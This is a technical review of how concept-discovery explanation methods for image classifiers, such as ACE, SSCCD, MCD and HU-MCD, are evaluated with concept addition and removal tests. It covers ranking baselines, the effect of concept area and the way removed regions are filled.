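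However, the reverse order is an easy baseline to beat. A TCAV score well below 0.5 means that a push towards the concept lowers the class score in most images, so a reversed list may start with negative concepts rather than ones that have no effect on the class score. Revealing negative concepts first would hold accuracy down and widen the gap between the curves. The random order is the fairer baseline for judging how much the ranking adds.

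Neither control accounts for area. Both compare five concepts with five other concepts, and one concept may cover half the picture while another covers a fiftieth. If high-ranked concepts tend to be large, they would do better in both comparisons just because showing or hiding them affects more pixels. The bias could also go the other way, since backgrounds such as asphalt are often large and rank low. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* divides each concept's importance score by a term for its number of segments, because that number varies between concepts. A third control for ACE's experiment, using random segments with the same total area as the top five concepts, would separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of size.

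### One ranking for every photograph

Even a concept with a TCAV score of 0.91 fails to raise the class score in 9% of the class's images, yet the test uses the same concept order for every image. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* points out that ACE does not measure how relevant a concept is to an individual image.

The order can fit an image poorly even when the concepts are good. For the European gallinule, a water bird, the draft reports a TCAV score of 0.73 for the grass in the background and 0.46 for parts of the bird. The addition test for this class would reveal grass before those parts of the bird. If a photograph shows a gallinule on open water, the grass step reveals either nothing or some green ripples that are closest to the grass examples.

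When a photograph lacks some of the top five concepts, adding the rest gives the classifier less of the image, and removing them leaves more of it intact. Missing concepts therefore make both tests more likely to fail, and the published figures probably understate what a ranking fitted to each photograph could achieve. Ghorbani and colleagues do not state whether an absent concept still counts as a step. In the invented example, skipping the missing logo would change both estimates from four to three.

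Assigning every segment to its nearest concept hides some of these absences, because few concepts will end up empty with 145 segments to distribute. If an image has no tyre, a dark window may be assigned to the tyre concept. The test then reveals the window at the tyre step, and the resulting change in accuracy counts towards the wrong concept.

Concepts could be ranked separately for each photograph. The draft suggests computing a heatmap and averaging its values over the pixels of each segment, although Ghorbani and colleagues propose this as another way of scoring concepts and do not test it. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* produces both a concept heatmap for each image and a list of scores for the class. But a per-image ranking would serve a different purpose. The claim behind ACE is that certain concepts matter for police vans in general, and applying one list to many photographs of vans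 is a fair test of that claim. It is a less accurate way to estimate each photograph's SSC and SDC, which are properties of the individual image.

### Concepts pasted on a blank image

In the addition test, the segments stay where they were in the photograph, so the classifier may be responding to their arrangement as well as to the concepts. For example, two tyres at the bottom of a blank picture with a row of windows above them suggest a vehicle. To test the concepts without this arrangement, Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. They made 100 such images for each class and checked how many the network assigned to that class.

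The network correctly classified more than 80% of the stitched images for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. Someone probably wrote the fraction 0.001 and added a percent sign. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because 40% is still 400 times the chance level.

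Random guessing is a weak baseline, and in the draft Ghorbani and colleagues also report a better one, the five lowest-ranked concepts. Images stitched together from these had a success rate of 1%, compared with an average of 39.6% for the top concepts. For each class, they chose the number of top concepts by cross-validation to get the highest success rate, whereas in the published version they used four throughout. This tuning gave the 39.6% some advantage that the 1% apparently did not have, but tuning alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap.

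The average also combines two different groups of classes. According to the draft, about half of the classes averaged more than 70%, so the rest must have averaged roughly 10% or less. Zebras, leopards and drilling platforms did best, with more than 80%. Police vans, jinrikishas (two-wheeled carriages pulled by a person) and bullet trains were close to zero. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network also needs the overall structure of these objects.

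For the police van, this means that removing the tyres and logo may change the prediction, but those concepts in a random arrangement are not sufficient for it. If the addition test succeeds for vans, it does so partly because of the segments' positions, which ACE's list does not include. Random arrangements may also fail for reasons unrelated to structure. Pasted segments may be the wrong size or cover one another, and the network may need a large, clear view of a van. Moving whole segments around within their original photographs, at their original size, would help to separate the effect of arrangement from the effects of size and overlap.

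### Choices left to anyone who repeats the experiment

Several details that could change the curves are missing from the published description.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not specify what fills the removed segments or the blank picture. In the draft, they surround each isolated segment with grey, at a pixel value of 117, when they run it through the network, and a replication would probably use the same grey throughout. The fill would then affect both which concept a segment is assigned to and the edited picture. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) lists the need to fill in around segments as one of ACE's drawbacks. The addition test depends most on the fill because its first pictures contain little else, which is why the SSCCD paper uses only the removal test.

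**Overlapping segments.** Every pixel belongs to three segments, which may have three different concepts. The draft removes near-duplicates during concept discovery by comparing the area two segments share with the area they cover together, but this doesn't help with a large segment that contains several small ones.

The removal test could cover a pixel as soon as it removes one of the pixel's concepts, or only after it removes all of them. Under the first rule, removing "tyre" also covers the pixels that "tyre" shares with "asphalt", so less of the image remains than the addition test would show after adding every concept except "tyre". The two tests then use different images for the same set of visible concepts, but the definitions of SSC and SDC assume one image per set. The second rule avoids this mismatch, but the wheel-edge pixel in the example would stay visible until the last step.

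Overlap also affects how much of the photograph five concepts amount to. Suppose that the top five account for a third of the area at each resolution. If the three resolutions agree perfectly, five concepts show a third of the picture. If the assignments are independent, a pixel stays hidden only when all three of its segments belong to other concepts, and the visible share is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

Real segmentations probably fall in between, because segments that cover the same pixels tend to look alike. Recognising a van from 70% of its photograph is much less surprising than recognising it from a third of it, so a replication should report the visible area at every step.

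The published sentence about assigning segments to concepts is garbled. It seems to mean that a segment joins the concept with the single closest example, while the draft refers to the nearest cluster, which could mean the one with the nearest centre. The two rules can give different results. If a segment is at distance 4 from one tyre example and 6 from the closest asphalt example, but 10 from the tyre cluster's centre and 8 from the asphalt cluster's centre, the first rule assigns it to tyre and the second to asphalt.

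ACE discards outliers and rare clusters during discovery, but Ghorbani and colleagues describe no such filter for the test photographs. A segment that matches no concept, such as a bystander's coat, would therefore be assigned to the nearest concept. A maximum distance would prevent that, but the test would then need a rule for whether to keep unassigned segments visible. The problem may be common, since the SSCCD team suspect that the concepts ACE finds in training images do not carry over well to test images.

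TCAV scores cannot exceed 1, so several concepts may tie at the top, and Ghorbani and colleagues give no rule for ordering tied concepts. They also do not say where they rank concepts that fail TCAV's significance test, or whether they leave them out.

The released code does not appear to settle these questions. The README for the *ACE* code (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) describes a script that finds a class's concepts and computes their TCAV scores, but mentions none for adding, removing or stitching concepts. The example command runs the script on the zebra class with GoogleNet, an older image network, at the layer "mixed4c". The code also supports Inception-V3 but, according to the README, includes weights only for GoogleNet. Someone repeating the published experiment has to supply the Inception-V3 weights, change the layer to "mixed_8", and write the addition and removal tests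 from scratch.

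## What do region-removal tests say about rival ways of finding concepts?

Later researchers reused the addition and removal tests to compare their own concept methods with ACE. ACE loses in all four main comparisons, and each team reports the best result for its own method. The margins are hard to interpret because the methods find different concepts, rank them differently and cover different amounts of the image with each concept.

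### The same kind of segments with different scores

The method in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, called CONE-SHAP, finds concepts much as ACE does. It keeps ACE's three sizes of segment but sorts them into 20 clusters per class instead of 25. The main change is in the importance scores. Where TCAV follows the gradient in activation space, CONE-SHAP covers segments of the image and records the drop in the class logit g:

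v(s) = g(x) − g(x without s)

The effect of a segment depends on what else is visible. The strings of a guitar are weak evidence without the body, which distinguishes a guitar from a violin. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, accounts for this by averaging a player's contribution over all possible teams. An image has more than 100 segments, which form far too many teams to test, so CONE-SHAP considers only a segment's neighbours, meaning segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. It samples five neighbours and computes the segment's Shapley value within that group. A concept's score is the average Shapley value of its segments.

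The researchers tested the rankings on Inception-V3 with 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They included two other removal-based scores. Occlusion covers one segment at a time, and Monte Carlo Shapley samples teams without restricting them to neighbours. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy after removing or adding the top concepts.

| Ranking | Remove 1 | Remove 3 | Remove 5 | Add 1 | Add 3 | Add 5 |
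|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (TCAV) | 61.0 | 36.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| Occlusion | 34.6 | 14.1 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 56.0 | 61.4 |
| Monte Carlo Shapley | 34.5 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 55.4 | 63.4 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

The first row is also a rough replication of the original ACE experiment. Inception-V3 classifies a little under 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so five concepts restored just over 60% of the original accuracy, and removing them eliminated about 77%. Ghorbani and colleagues reported roughly 80% for addition and more than 80% for removal. The removal result was therefore close to the original, but the addition result was about 20 points lower.

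The biggest gap in the table is between TCAV and the three removal-based scores. After one removal, those three are within half a point of each other and more than 26 points ahead of TCAV. CONE-SHAP never leads the better of the other two by more than about six points. Taking account of neighbours may help, but most of the improvement over ACE comes from scoring concepts by removal. Scoring them this way is a considerable advantage in a removal test, because the ranking and the test use nearly the same operation.

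Concept size may also contribute. Covering a coarse segment hides more of the image than covering a fine one, so removal-based scores tend to favour concepts made of large segments. The top concept that alone restores 47% accuracy, compared with 12% for TCAV's top concept, may often be a large piece of the object. The researchers counted concepts but did not report how many pixels each one covered, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from better ranking and how much from a preference for larger concepts.

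### Correlating scores with effects

A removal curve depends only on the order of the concepts. To test the scores themselves, the CONE-SHAP team correlated them with the measured effects, a criterion they call faithfulness. For each concept they average the drop in the network's output when they cover all its segments, then divide by the number of segments:

effect per segment = average drop / number of segments in the concept

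For the top five concepts, the correlation between score and effect was 0.95 for CONE-SHAP, 0.93 for Monte Carlo Shapley, 0.92 for Occlusion and 0.45 for ACE.

The division is meant to make large and small concepts comparable, but the number of segments is a poor measure of area when the segments come from three resolutions. A coarse segment covers about 1/15 of the image and a fine one about 1/80, so in a photograph where "road" consists of three coarse segments and "wheel" of three fine ones, the road takes up 20% of the image and the wheels 3.75%. If covering the road lowers the logit by 3 and covering the wheels lowers it by 1.5, the road has twice the effect of the wheels per segment (1.0 against 0.5), but the wheels have more than twice the effect of the road per tenth of the image (4.0 against 1.5).

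The high correlations are also partly due to how the scores are calculated. Occlusion scores a concept by the average effect of covering its segments one at a time, and the criterion compares that with the effect per segment of covering them all at once. If the segments acted independently on the logit, the two quantities would be proportional and the correlation would be exactly 1. Occlusion's 0.92 therefore shows mainly that the segments' effects nearly add up. TCAV scores have no such built-in relation to the criterion and were never designed to measure the size of effects, but ACE's 0.45 is still a poor result for anyone who wants to read TCAV scores that way.

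### Counting concepts or counting pixels

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* plots accuracy against the share of pixels covered instead of the number of concepts removed. It argues that this is essential for a fair comparison because segment sizes differ between methods.

Their method differs from ACE at every stage and does not segment the image. A convolutional layer computes a separate list of activations for each position in a coarse grid over the image, and the method tries to write each list as a weighted sum of a few others. Lists that can be built from one another lie in a common subspace, and each such subspace becomes a concept. Because a subspace can have many dimensions, a single "jersey" concept can include jerseys of many colours, whereas a method limited to single directions might need a separate concept for each colour. To locate the concept in a photograph,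 the method finds the grid positions whose activations lie close to the subspace and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image.

The test used a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes, with five SSCCD concepts per class. The team removed SSCCD's concepts in an order computed for each photograph. For ACE, they had only the class-wide TCAV order, from which they dropped concepts that failed the significance test. Accuracy fell most sharply for SSCCD, which the team shows as a curve without a summary number. The curve rose slightly after the last concept was removed. The team suggests that this step probably covered background that had counted slightly against the class, while parts of the object were still visible.

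SSCCD had two advantages in this comparison that were unrelated to its concepts. First, its ordering of concepts was fitted to each photograph. Second, the team ranked the concepts with PredDiff, which measures how the prediction changes when a region is replaced, and used the same replacement algorithm for the ranking and the test. They acknowledge that a consistent comparison needs to separate finding concepts from scoring them, and warn that the results may depend strongly on what fills the removed regions.

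Plotting by area can reverse the verdict. Suppose a network classifies 80% of whole photographs correctly. One method finds broad concepts, the first of which covers 40% of the pixels. Another finds fine concepts that cover 5% each. The numbers are invented:

| Removed | Pixels covered | Accuracy | Accuracy after covering random segments of the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 broad concept | 40% | 30% | 50% |
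| 1 fine concept | 5% | 65% | 78% |
| 4 fine concepts | 20% | 28% | 68% |

Removing one concept lowers accuracy to 30% with the broad method and 65% with the fine method. But removing four fine concepts lowers it to 28% while covering half as many pixels as the broad concept, so the fine method has more effect for the area covered. The last column shows why the raw drop is misleading. In this example, covering a random 40% of the image lowers accuracy by 30 points, and covering the broad concept lowers it by only 20 more. Covering the four fine concepts lowers it by 40 points more than covering random segments of the same area.

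Measuring removal by area can also bias the comparison. If a network recognises container ships partly by the sea, and the sea fills half the picture, an accurate ranking would remove the sea early but look poor on a plot by area. SDC is defined by the number of concepts removed, while a plot by area is closer to Dabkowski and Gal's smallest destroying region. A comparison should therefore report results by both concept count and area, ideally with a random control matched for area.

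### Is a single decisive concept a good result?

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, extended their SSCCD method so that its importance scores come directly from the network's own weights. They apply it at the last hidden layer, where only averaging over positions and a linear step remain. The averaged activations a split into one part per concept and a remainder that belongs to none. With w as the weights for the class and b as a constant, the logit is then

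g = a₁·w + a₂·w + … + aₖ·w + a_rest·w + b

Each term is the contribution of one concept in that photograph, and no separate attribution method is needed.

The number of concepts is still a free choice. The team settled it by adding concepts until they reached a completeness score of 0.5, which means that the concepts together span half of the squared length of w. They compared several ways of finding the concepts, on ten classes and a ResNet50 with an updated training procedure:

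| Way of finding concepts | Average number of concepts | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| The same, with concepts forced to be orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| Principal components, as in ICE | 146.7 | 1 |

Even at the same completeness, the methods need very different numbers of concepts, with principal components needing more than 50 times as many as k-means. ACE has no completeness score, so the team could not match it to the others. The effect of the threshold also depends on the network. For beach wagons, five MCD concepts reached a completeness of 0.49 on this ResNet50 but 0.89 on a ResNet50 with the original training, so the same threshold would probably have produced a much shorter list of concepts on the older network.

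Vielhaben and colleagues assigned each part of the photograph to its most active concept, then removed the concepts in order of their contribution to that photograph's logit. With principal components and with the orthogonal version, the first removal caused nearly all the drop in accuracy. Of the remaining methods, accuracy fell most steeply with sparse subspace clustering, ahead of k-means and ACE, and they concluded that its concepts were the most faithful.

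This conclusion depends on how they treat the two methods that levelled off. They think accuracy should fall sharply, but not after a single concept is removed. A method could get the steepest fall by assigning the whole object to one concept, and the explanation would then be no more informative than a heatmap.

That rule conflicts with the definition of SDC, under which one decisive concept is a perfect score. If a network identifies police vans by the logo alone, a correct explanation should rank the logo first, and covering it should destroy the prediction. An explanation that spread the damage over five concepts would misdescribe this network, yet it would count as better under the rule. Requiring a gradual fall assumes that the network combines several concepts, which is one of the things the test is meant to check.

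The rule reflects a reasonable worry about the size of the concept, though. A decisive "dog" region that covers 50% of the pixels is uninformative, unlike a decisive logo that covers 3%. One could keep the definition and account for size by cutting the decisive region into smaller pieces and checking whether removing just one of them destroys the prediction. This would change little for the logo, but it might show that removing the dog's head is enough, or that every part of the dog has to be removed.

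Plotting accuracy against the area removed already penalises some oversized concepts but can make others look better than they should. Suppose the dog covers half the image and a method removes it in one step, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 10%. If the network relies on the head, a method that separates the head from the fur will get the same fall after covering far fewer pixels, and will rightly look better. But if any part of the dog is enough for recognition, a method that removes the dog in four equal pieces might record accuracies of 79%, 77%, 70% and 10%. When a quarter of the image is covered, its curve is at 77%, while the straight line drawn for the one-step method passes through 45%. Both methods reach 10% once the whole dog is removed, and the one-step method looks better only because the line fills in accuracies that were never measured. A stepped curve that stays at the last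 measured accuracy until the next removal would avoid this.

The way the orthogonal version chooses concepts may plausibly explain why a single one dominates. The procedure first picks the subspace that raises completeness most, then rotates each later one until it is at right angles to those already chosen. If the dog's head and fur share some directions in activation space, the concept chosen first keeps all of them and is credited with their contribution. The unconstrained version did separate head from fur in a photograph of a golden retriever, and four of its five concepts made notable contributions. This supports the team's case that forced orthogonality hides distinctions the network makes, but it doesn't establish that the network needs both the head and the fur to recognise a dog.

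### Sharper outlines or better concepts

MCD's concept regions have rough edges because the method enlarges them from a coarse grid of activations. HU-MCD (Grobrugge, 2025), the "human-understandable" version, addresses this by taking segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people checked or drew. HU-MCD uses 400 photographs per class, keeps segments that cover at least 1% of the image, and computes their activations with a masking technique that avoids a coloured fill. It groups the segments by sparse subspace clustering, setting the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, and scores the concepts as MCD does.

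Grobrugge compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on 500 validation photographs, 50 from each of the ten classes MCD had used. The addition and removal tests were called C-Insertion and C-Deletion, names that other researchers use for tests in activation space. HU-MCD had the best removal curve. In the addition test, ACE performed close to random, and HU-MCD was better than MCD at some points and about equal at others. The results are curves plotted by area, as with the two earlier methods.

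The curves include only concepts that appear in at least 75% of the photographs, so that each point averages over enough photographs. This threshold is statistically sensible, but it excludes the concepts that vary most between photographs. The test would never remove a police logo visible in 60% of the vans, however much it affected the classification where it appeared. The threshold also favours methods whose important concepts appear in nearly every photograph.

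The shape of the removed regions can also affect the comparison. An HU-MCD segment that follows the edge of a wheel contains almost nothing but wheel, while a block from MCD's grid may also contain bodywork and road. Covering the same number of pixels therefore removes more of the wheel with HU-MCD, so its curve could fall faster even if both methods had identified the same concepts and ranked them identically. One could check this by keeping MCD's concepts and assigning each Segment Anything outline to the concept most active inside it.

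HU-MCD's clearest gain was in how well people could recognise its concepts. Grobrugge asked 41 participants to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% for random guessing. MCD had beaten ACE in its own removal test but came last here, so a good removal curve doesn't show that people can tell the concepts apart.

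### Removal tests in 2026

Recent papers use the same kind of test under other names. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a method that locates named concepts in an image, removes each region and measures the drop in the logit of the predicted class. The paper compares this method with CE-FAM, which also locates each concept in every image, and uses the same removal procedure for both. It leaves out two well-known rivals that link concepts to neurons without giving each concept a definite region. OCCAM produced usable concept regions for 99.6% of images and CE-FAM for 82.0%, so CE-FAM's average drop depends on whether the remaining 18% of images count as zero or are excluded. Drops in the logit also grow with the size of the removed region, as drops in accuracy do.

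OCCAM removes concepts one at a time, so unlike SDC, it can miss concepts that compensate for each other's removal. Canizales and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that score concepts individually, so they search for minimal sets of concepts.

The test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is closer to the original pair, although it removes concepts from the model's internal values rather than the image. The classifiers compute every class score from a layer of named concepts, so the contribution of each concept is known. The researchers keep only the top concepts, or remove only those, and compare the result with doing the same to an equal number of concepts chosen at random from those that contribute positively to the prediction. This baseline is harder to beat than a reversed list or a draw from all concepts. They point out that each image uses few concepts, so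 a random selection has a fair chance of including one that matters. The two sets match in number but not in the size of their contributions, which are larger for the top concepts by definition.

### Giving discovery and ranking separate scores

ACE, SSCCD, MCD and HU-MCD each find concepts and then rank them, but a removal curve reflects the combined result of both steps. A method with excellent concepts and a bad ranking can get the same curve as one with mediocre concepts and a good ranking. Testing every set of concepts with every ranking method would separate the two effects.

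Suppose that researchers take the concepts from ACE and MCD and rank each set in three ways: at random, by TCAV score, and by the effect of removing each concept alone. They use the same fill throughout and record accuracy when 20% of the pixels are covered. The results, again invented, might be:

| Concepts | Random order | TCAV order | Removal-effect order | Best order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
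| ACE | 60% | 50% | 36% | 32% |
| MCD | 58% | 47% | 33% | 30% |

A comparison like the published ones would set ACE in TCAV order (50%) against MCD in an order fitted to each photograph (33%), giving MCD a 17-point advantage. Within a single column, where both methods use the same ranking, the concepts account for only about 3 of those points. The other 14 come from the ranking, and ACE could gain them too by changing how it scores its concepts.

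The last column removes ranking from the comparison. MCD has about five concepts per class, so each photograph has only about 32 subsets of concepts, and the classifier can run on all of them. That gives the exact SDC for each photograph under the chosen fill. For ACE's longer lists, one can test every set of up to three concepts and use ranked removal to bound the rest. The comparison should also use lists of several lengths from each method, say 5, 10 and 20 concepts, since the method that looks best with five may not look best with 20.

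Existing studies have used parts of this design. The SSCCD team also removed their concepts in random order, which tests the ranking while the concepts stay the same. Bhusal and colleagues kept the importance score the same and varied the concepts, applying one score to both FACE's and CRAFT's concepts in activation space. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insist that importance measures can be compared only on the same concepts from the same layer, because the number of concepts and the spread of importance among them would otherwise affect the result.

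They also found an equivalent of the whole-object problem in activation space. A few of their concepts were "always on", and deleting these caused a steep drop in the target logit. They therefore repeated the test at early layers with those concepts protected from deletion, and their own measure still did best at ranking the rest. The same precaution would work for image regions, where researchers could leave the largest concept in place and compare how well the methods rank the others.

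## How much does the score depend on what replaces a removed region?

The fill that replaces a removed region affects the result even when two concept methods use the same one. Convolutional networks, which most of the experiments so far use, need a value for every pixel, so a removal test can't leave a hole in the photograph. Grey patches over a police van's tyres differ from what the classifier saw in training and keep the shape of the tyres, so the change in accuracy isn't due only to the loss of the tyres.

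### What a covered image does to a classifier

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet50 on them. With half of each picture covered at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter covered, the network's wrong predictions were already largely unrelated to the original label. Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, although this should have had little effect.

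The choice of replacement can make a removal test useless for comparing rankings. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions with LIME, a method that scores regions by switching them on and off. They removed the top regions according to four rankings: LIME's ranking for a ResNet50, its ranking for a copy trained with a different random seed, its ranking for a different type of network, and a random ranking. All four changed the ResNet50's predictions at about the same rate. LIME may be partly at fault, because it also covers regions to compute its scores. When LIME was run with eight different fill colours, its top regions for any two colours agreed barely more than random selections would.

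The score can depend on the pattern of the removed regions as well as their replacement colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that covering random squares lowered a ResNet50's accuracy faster than covering the most important regions first. They attribute this to the crossword-like pattern that scattered squares make, whereas the important regions tend to form one connected patch. The effect is probably weaker in concept tests, which use larger, connected segments. Still, a random control should match the top concepts in both the size of the covered area and how scattered it is.

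Replacing a region can make an image look unnatural, which usually lowers the score for the correct class, but the outline of the replaced region can raise it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a ResNet-18 trained only on masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an explanation had removed. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the masked photographs did. In a concept test that shows the road and sky around a van but leaves the van grey, the van-shaped hole could reveal the class in the same way.

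### Why the addition test suffers more

If a fill confuses the classifier, more concepts must be added in the addition test before the classifier predicts the right class, and fewer must be removed in the removal test before it stops predicting that class. This makes the SSC larger and the SDC smaller than the evidence in the concepts justifies. A fill that reveals the class, for instance through an outline, has the opposite effect on both. Because the definitions of SSC and SDC specify a fill, each count can be correct for that fill and still be a poor measure of how much the classifier needs the concepts.

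The choice of fill affects the addition test more because that test starts with a picture that is all fill. In the earlier example of a van seen from behind, the picture is still 94% fill after the addition test has revealed the tyres. At the same step of the removal test, fill covers only 6%. A small SSC therefore depends on how the classifier handles pictures that are almost blank, while a small SDC depends on how it handles pictures that are nearly complete.

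The SSCCD team skipped the addition test because it would need a high-quality fill to keep the images close to real photographs. Grobrugge ran the test and attributes its greater difficulty to the fully masked starting image. ACE's near-random result in that test might therefore reflect a bad ranking, bad concepts or the unfamiliar images.

The removal test has the same problem in its later steps. If a classifier can recognise a van from many separate cues, its prediction may not change until most of the photograph is covered. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* warns that scores for heavily covered images may be unreliable. It also suggests that a different fill would usually change the measured values but not the ranking of methods. Later work by the same three researchers casts doubt on that claim.

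### Flat colour and blur

Filling the removed region with grey takes the least computation, since each step needs only one run of the classifier. The score then measures only whether the classifier still recognises, for example, a van when part of the photograph is flat grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey disrupted the classifier's predictions less than black did, but the disruption also depends on how the network was trained.

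*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet50s by covering random segments of images with the dataset's average colour. The standard model's confidence in the right class fell, but the confidence of the other, trained with a newer procedure on heavily altered images, stayed high even when much of the photograph was gone. The SSCCD experiments used standard weights, while Grobrugge took weights from the library that supplies the newer version. Accuracy curves from SSCCD and Grobrugge are therefore hard to compare, even for the same concepts.

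Blurring a region keeps its colours and rough shapes, so the picture stays closer to a real photograph. The score then shows whether the classifier depends on the fine detail there. Blur may make a police logo unreadable but leave a tyre as a dark disc that the classifier can still use. As Balasubramanian and Feizi note, a network that is robust to blur may show no drop even when the blurred region is one it relies on heavily.

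### Filling the gap with plausible content

Classical inpainting algorithms fill the gap by spreading the surrounding colours into it. The SSCCD team used this method to remove concepts. If the removed region is a logo on a van's white door, the algorithm fills it with white, and the score measures whether the classifier recognises the van with its logo blended into the bodywork. Inpainting takes little computation and hides the region's outline better than a grey fill does. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposes a variant that adds noise to reduce what the mask reveals. Inpainting works less well for large gaps because they have few nearby pixels to copy from.

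A diffusion model, a network trained to generate images, can paint realistic content into the gap instead. Let S be the visible part of the image x, and let X be one possible content for the rest. If the model draws X with probability p(X | x_S), the average prediction over many such completions is

f(x_S) = Σ p(X | x_S) · f(x_S, X)

This measures a well-defined quantity, the classifier's average prediction over everything the hidden part might plausibly contain. That average can differ from the prediction for a van without tyres. Suppose nine completions in ten put tyres back under the van, and the classifier gives "police van" a probability of 0.9 with tyres and 0.3 without. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Removing the tyres then seems to lower the probability by 0.06, although it would fall by 0.6 for an actual van without tyres. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise this problem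 with the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may paint back in.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much probability a classifier keeps on the original class, on average, as they remove random segments. Of the fills they compared, diffusion preserved the most. They treat a high value as a sign that the filled images are reliable, but a generator that repaints the missing evidence would also get a high value. Their best evidence against repainting comes from a vision transformer, a type of network that can skip parts of an image altogether. On that network, filling segments with diffusion and skipping them gave similar predictions and activations. Repainting therefore probably did not have a large effect for randomly chosen segments, though it could for a concept that is easy to guess from its surroundings.

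Replacement pixels need to fit the rest of the image as well as look realistic. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps with pieces of other training photographs, the probability of the original class fell steeply. Each piece looked natural but didn't match the rest of the picture. Diffusion avoids this by matching the surroundings, but it takes much more computation.

### Masking carried through the layers

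Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method, layer masking, runs a convolutional network on the visible region alone. A mask accompanies the image, with 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. At each convolutional layer, the method does the following:

1. It sets the hidden positions to zero.
2. It pads the visible region outwards by giving each hidden position at the edge the average of its visible neighbours. It repeats this until the padding is as wide as the layer's filter.
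3. It runs the layer on the padded input.
4. It updates the mask, marking an output position as visible if its filter touched at least one visible input.

In symbols, for a layer g with input x and mask m,

g_m(x, m) = (g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m))

Layer masking needs the padding because a sudden change from image to zeros would activate the filters that respond to edges. In its final layers, a ResNet averages each feature over all positions, while layer masking averages over only the visible ones. If 10 of 49 positions are visible with values that add up to 20, and the other 39 are zero, the ordinary average is about 0.41 and the masked average is 2.

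With this method, a ResNet50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when random squares hid up to half of each image. The score reflects what the classifier predicts from the visible part alone more closely than a score based on a grey fill. However, researchers need access to every layer and have to adapt each type of layer. The padding is also still a guess about what lies just beyond the edge of the visible part.

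Grobrugge had to modify the method for HU-MCD, whose segments follow the edges of objects closely. Padding a tyre segment with its own colours can erase the tyre's round outline, which is legitimate evidence for the classifier. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer, so that the first filters, which are 7 pixels wide in a ResNet50, still cover a narrow strip of the surroundings. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD first shrinks it by the width of the filter. Such a segment is often background, such as the road around a van, and its inner edge would otherwise leak the van's outline.

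Removal is simpler with vision transformers, which divide the image into squares and process each one as a separate item, so the test can simply drop the squares to be removed. Jain and colleagues repeated their comparison of four explanations on such a network, and the network's own explanation now did clearly better than the random one. But squares can't follow the edge of a wheel, so removing one concept also removes bits of its neighbours. The result also applies only to the transformer, and someone who wants to explain an Inception-V3 can't substitute a different network.

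### Retraining the classifier

Another remedy is to train the model on images with missing regions. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out at random. Its predictions then changed less when squares were removed, and its own explanation did better than the other three in the removal test.

Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is practical for one network but not for every fill and segmentation. More seriously, the score now describes a different classifier. The original may recognise police vans by the logo alone, while the retrained one, which was often trained on vans with the logo covered, may have learned to use the windows too. The test would then correctly show that the retrained network doesn't need the logo, but this result would mislead anyone interested in the original.

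An older procedure, remove and retrain, covers the pixels that the explanation under test selects and trains a new copy of the classifier on the covered images. The covered regions are not random, so the new copy can learn to recognise classes from their outlines. The score therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the covered images, including the shapes of the covered regions.

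### Editing the concept out of the photograph

An image generator can also redraw the whole photograph without the concept. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 41 concepts, each paired with one ImageNet class, such as grass with golf balls or stripes with zebras. For each pair, they took 50 photographs of the class and had GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model, remove the concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. Making these edits and generating some of the concept pictures for other parts of the study took up to eight hours and cost about $150 in total.

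They ran the original and edited photographs through four networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt). For each concept, they recorded the fall in the class probability and the fall in the concept's importance score under Visual-TCAV, a successor to TCAV that measures the size of a concept's effect as well as its sign. The two falls had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.656, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order. Edits that reduced a concept's importance more therefore tended to lower the class probability more.

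Astolfi and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that the removal works, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Visual-TCAV computes its scores from gradients of the class output. If an edit lowers that output for another reason, such as an altered background or a slightly artificial look, the Visual-TCAV score may fall too. Replacing an unrelated object of similar size in the same photographs would show how much of the fall comes from the editing itself.

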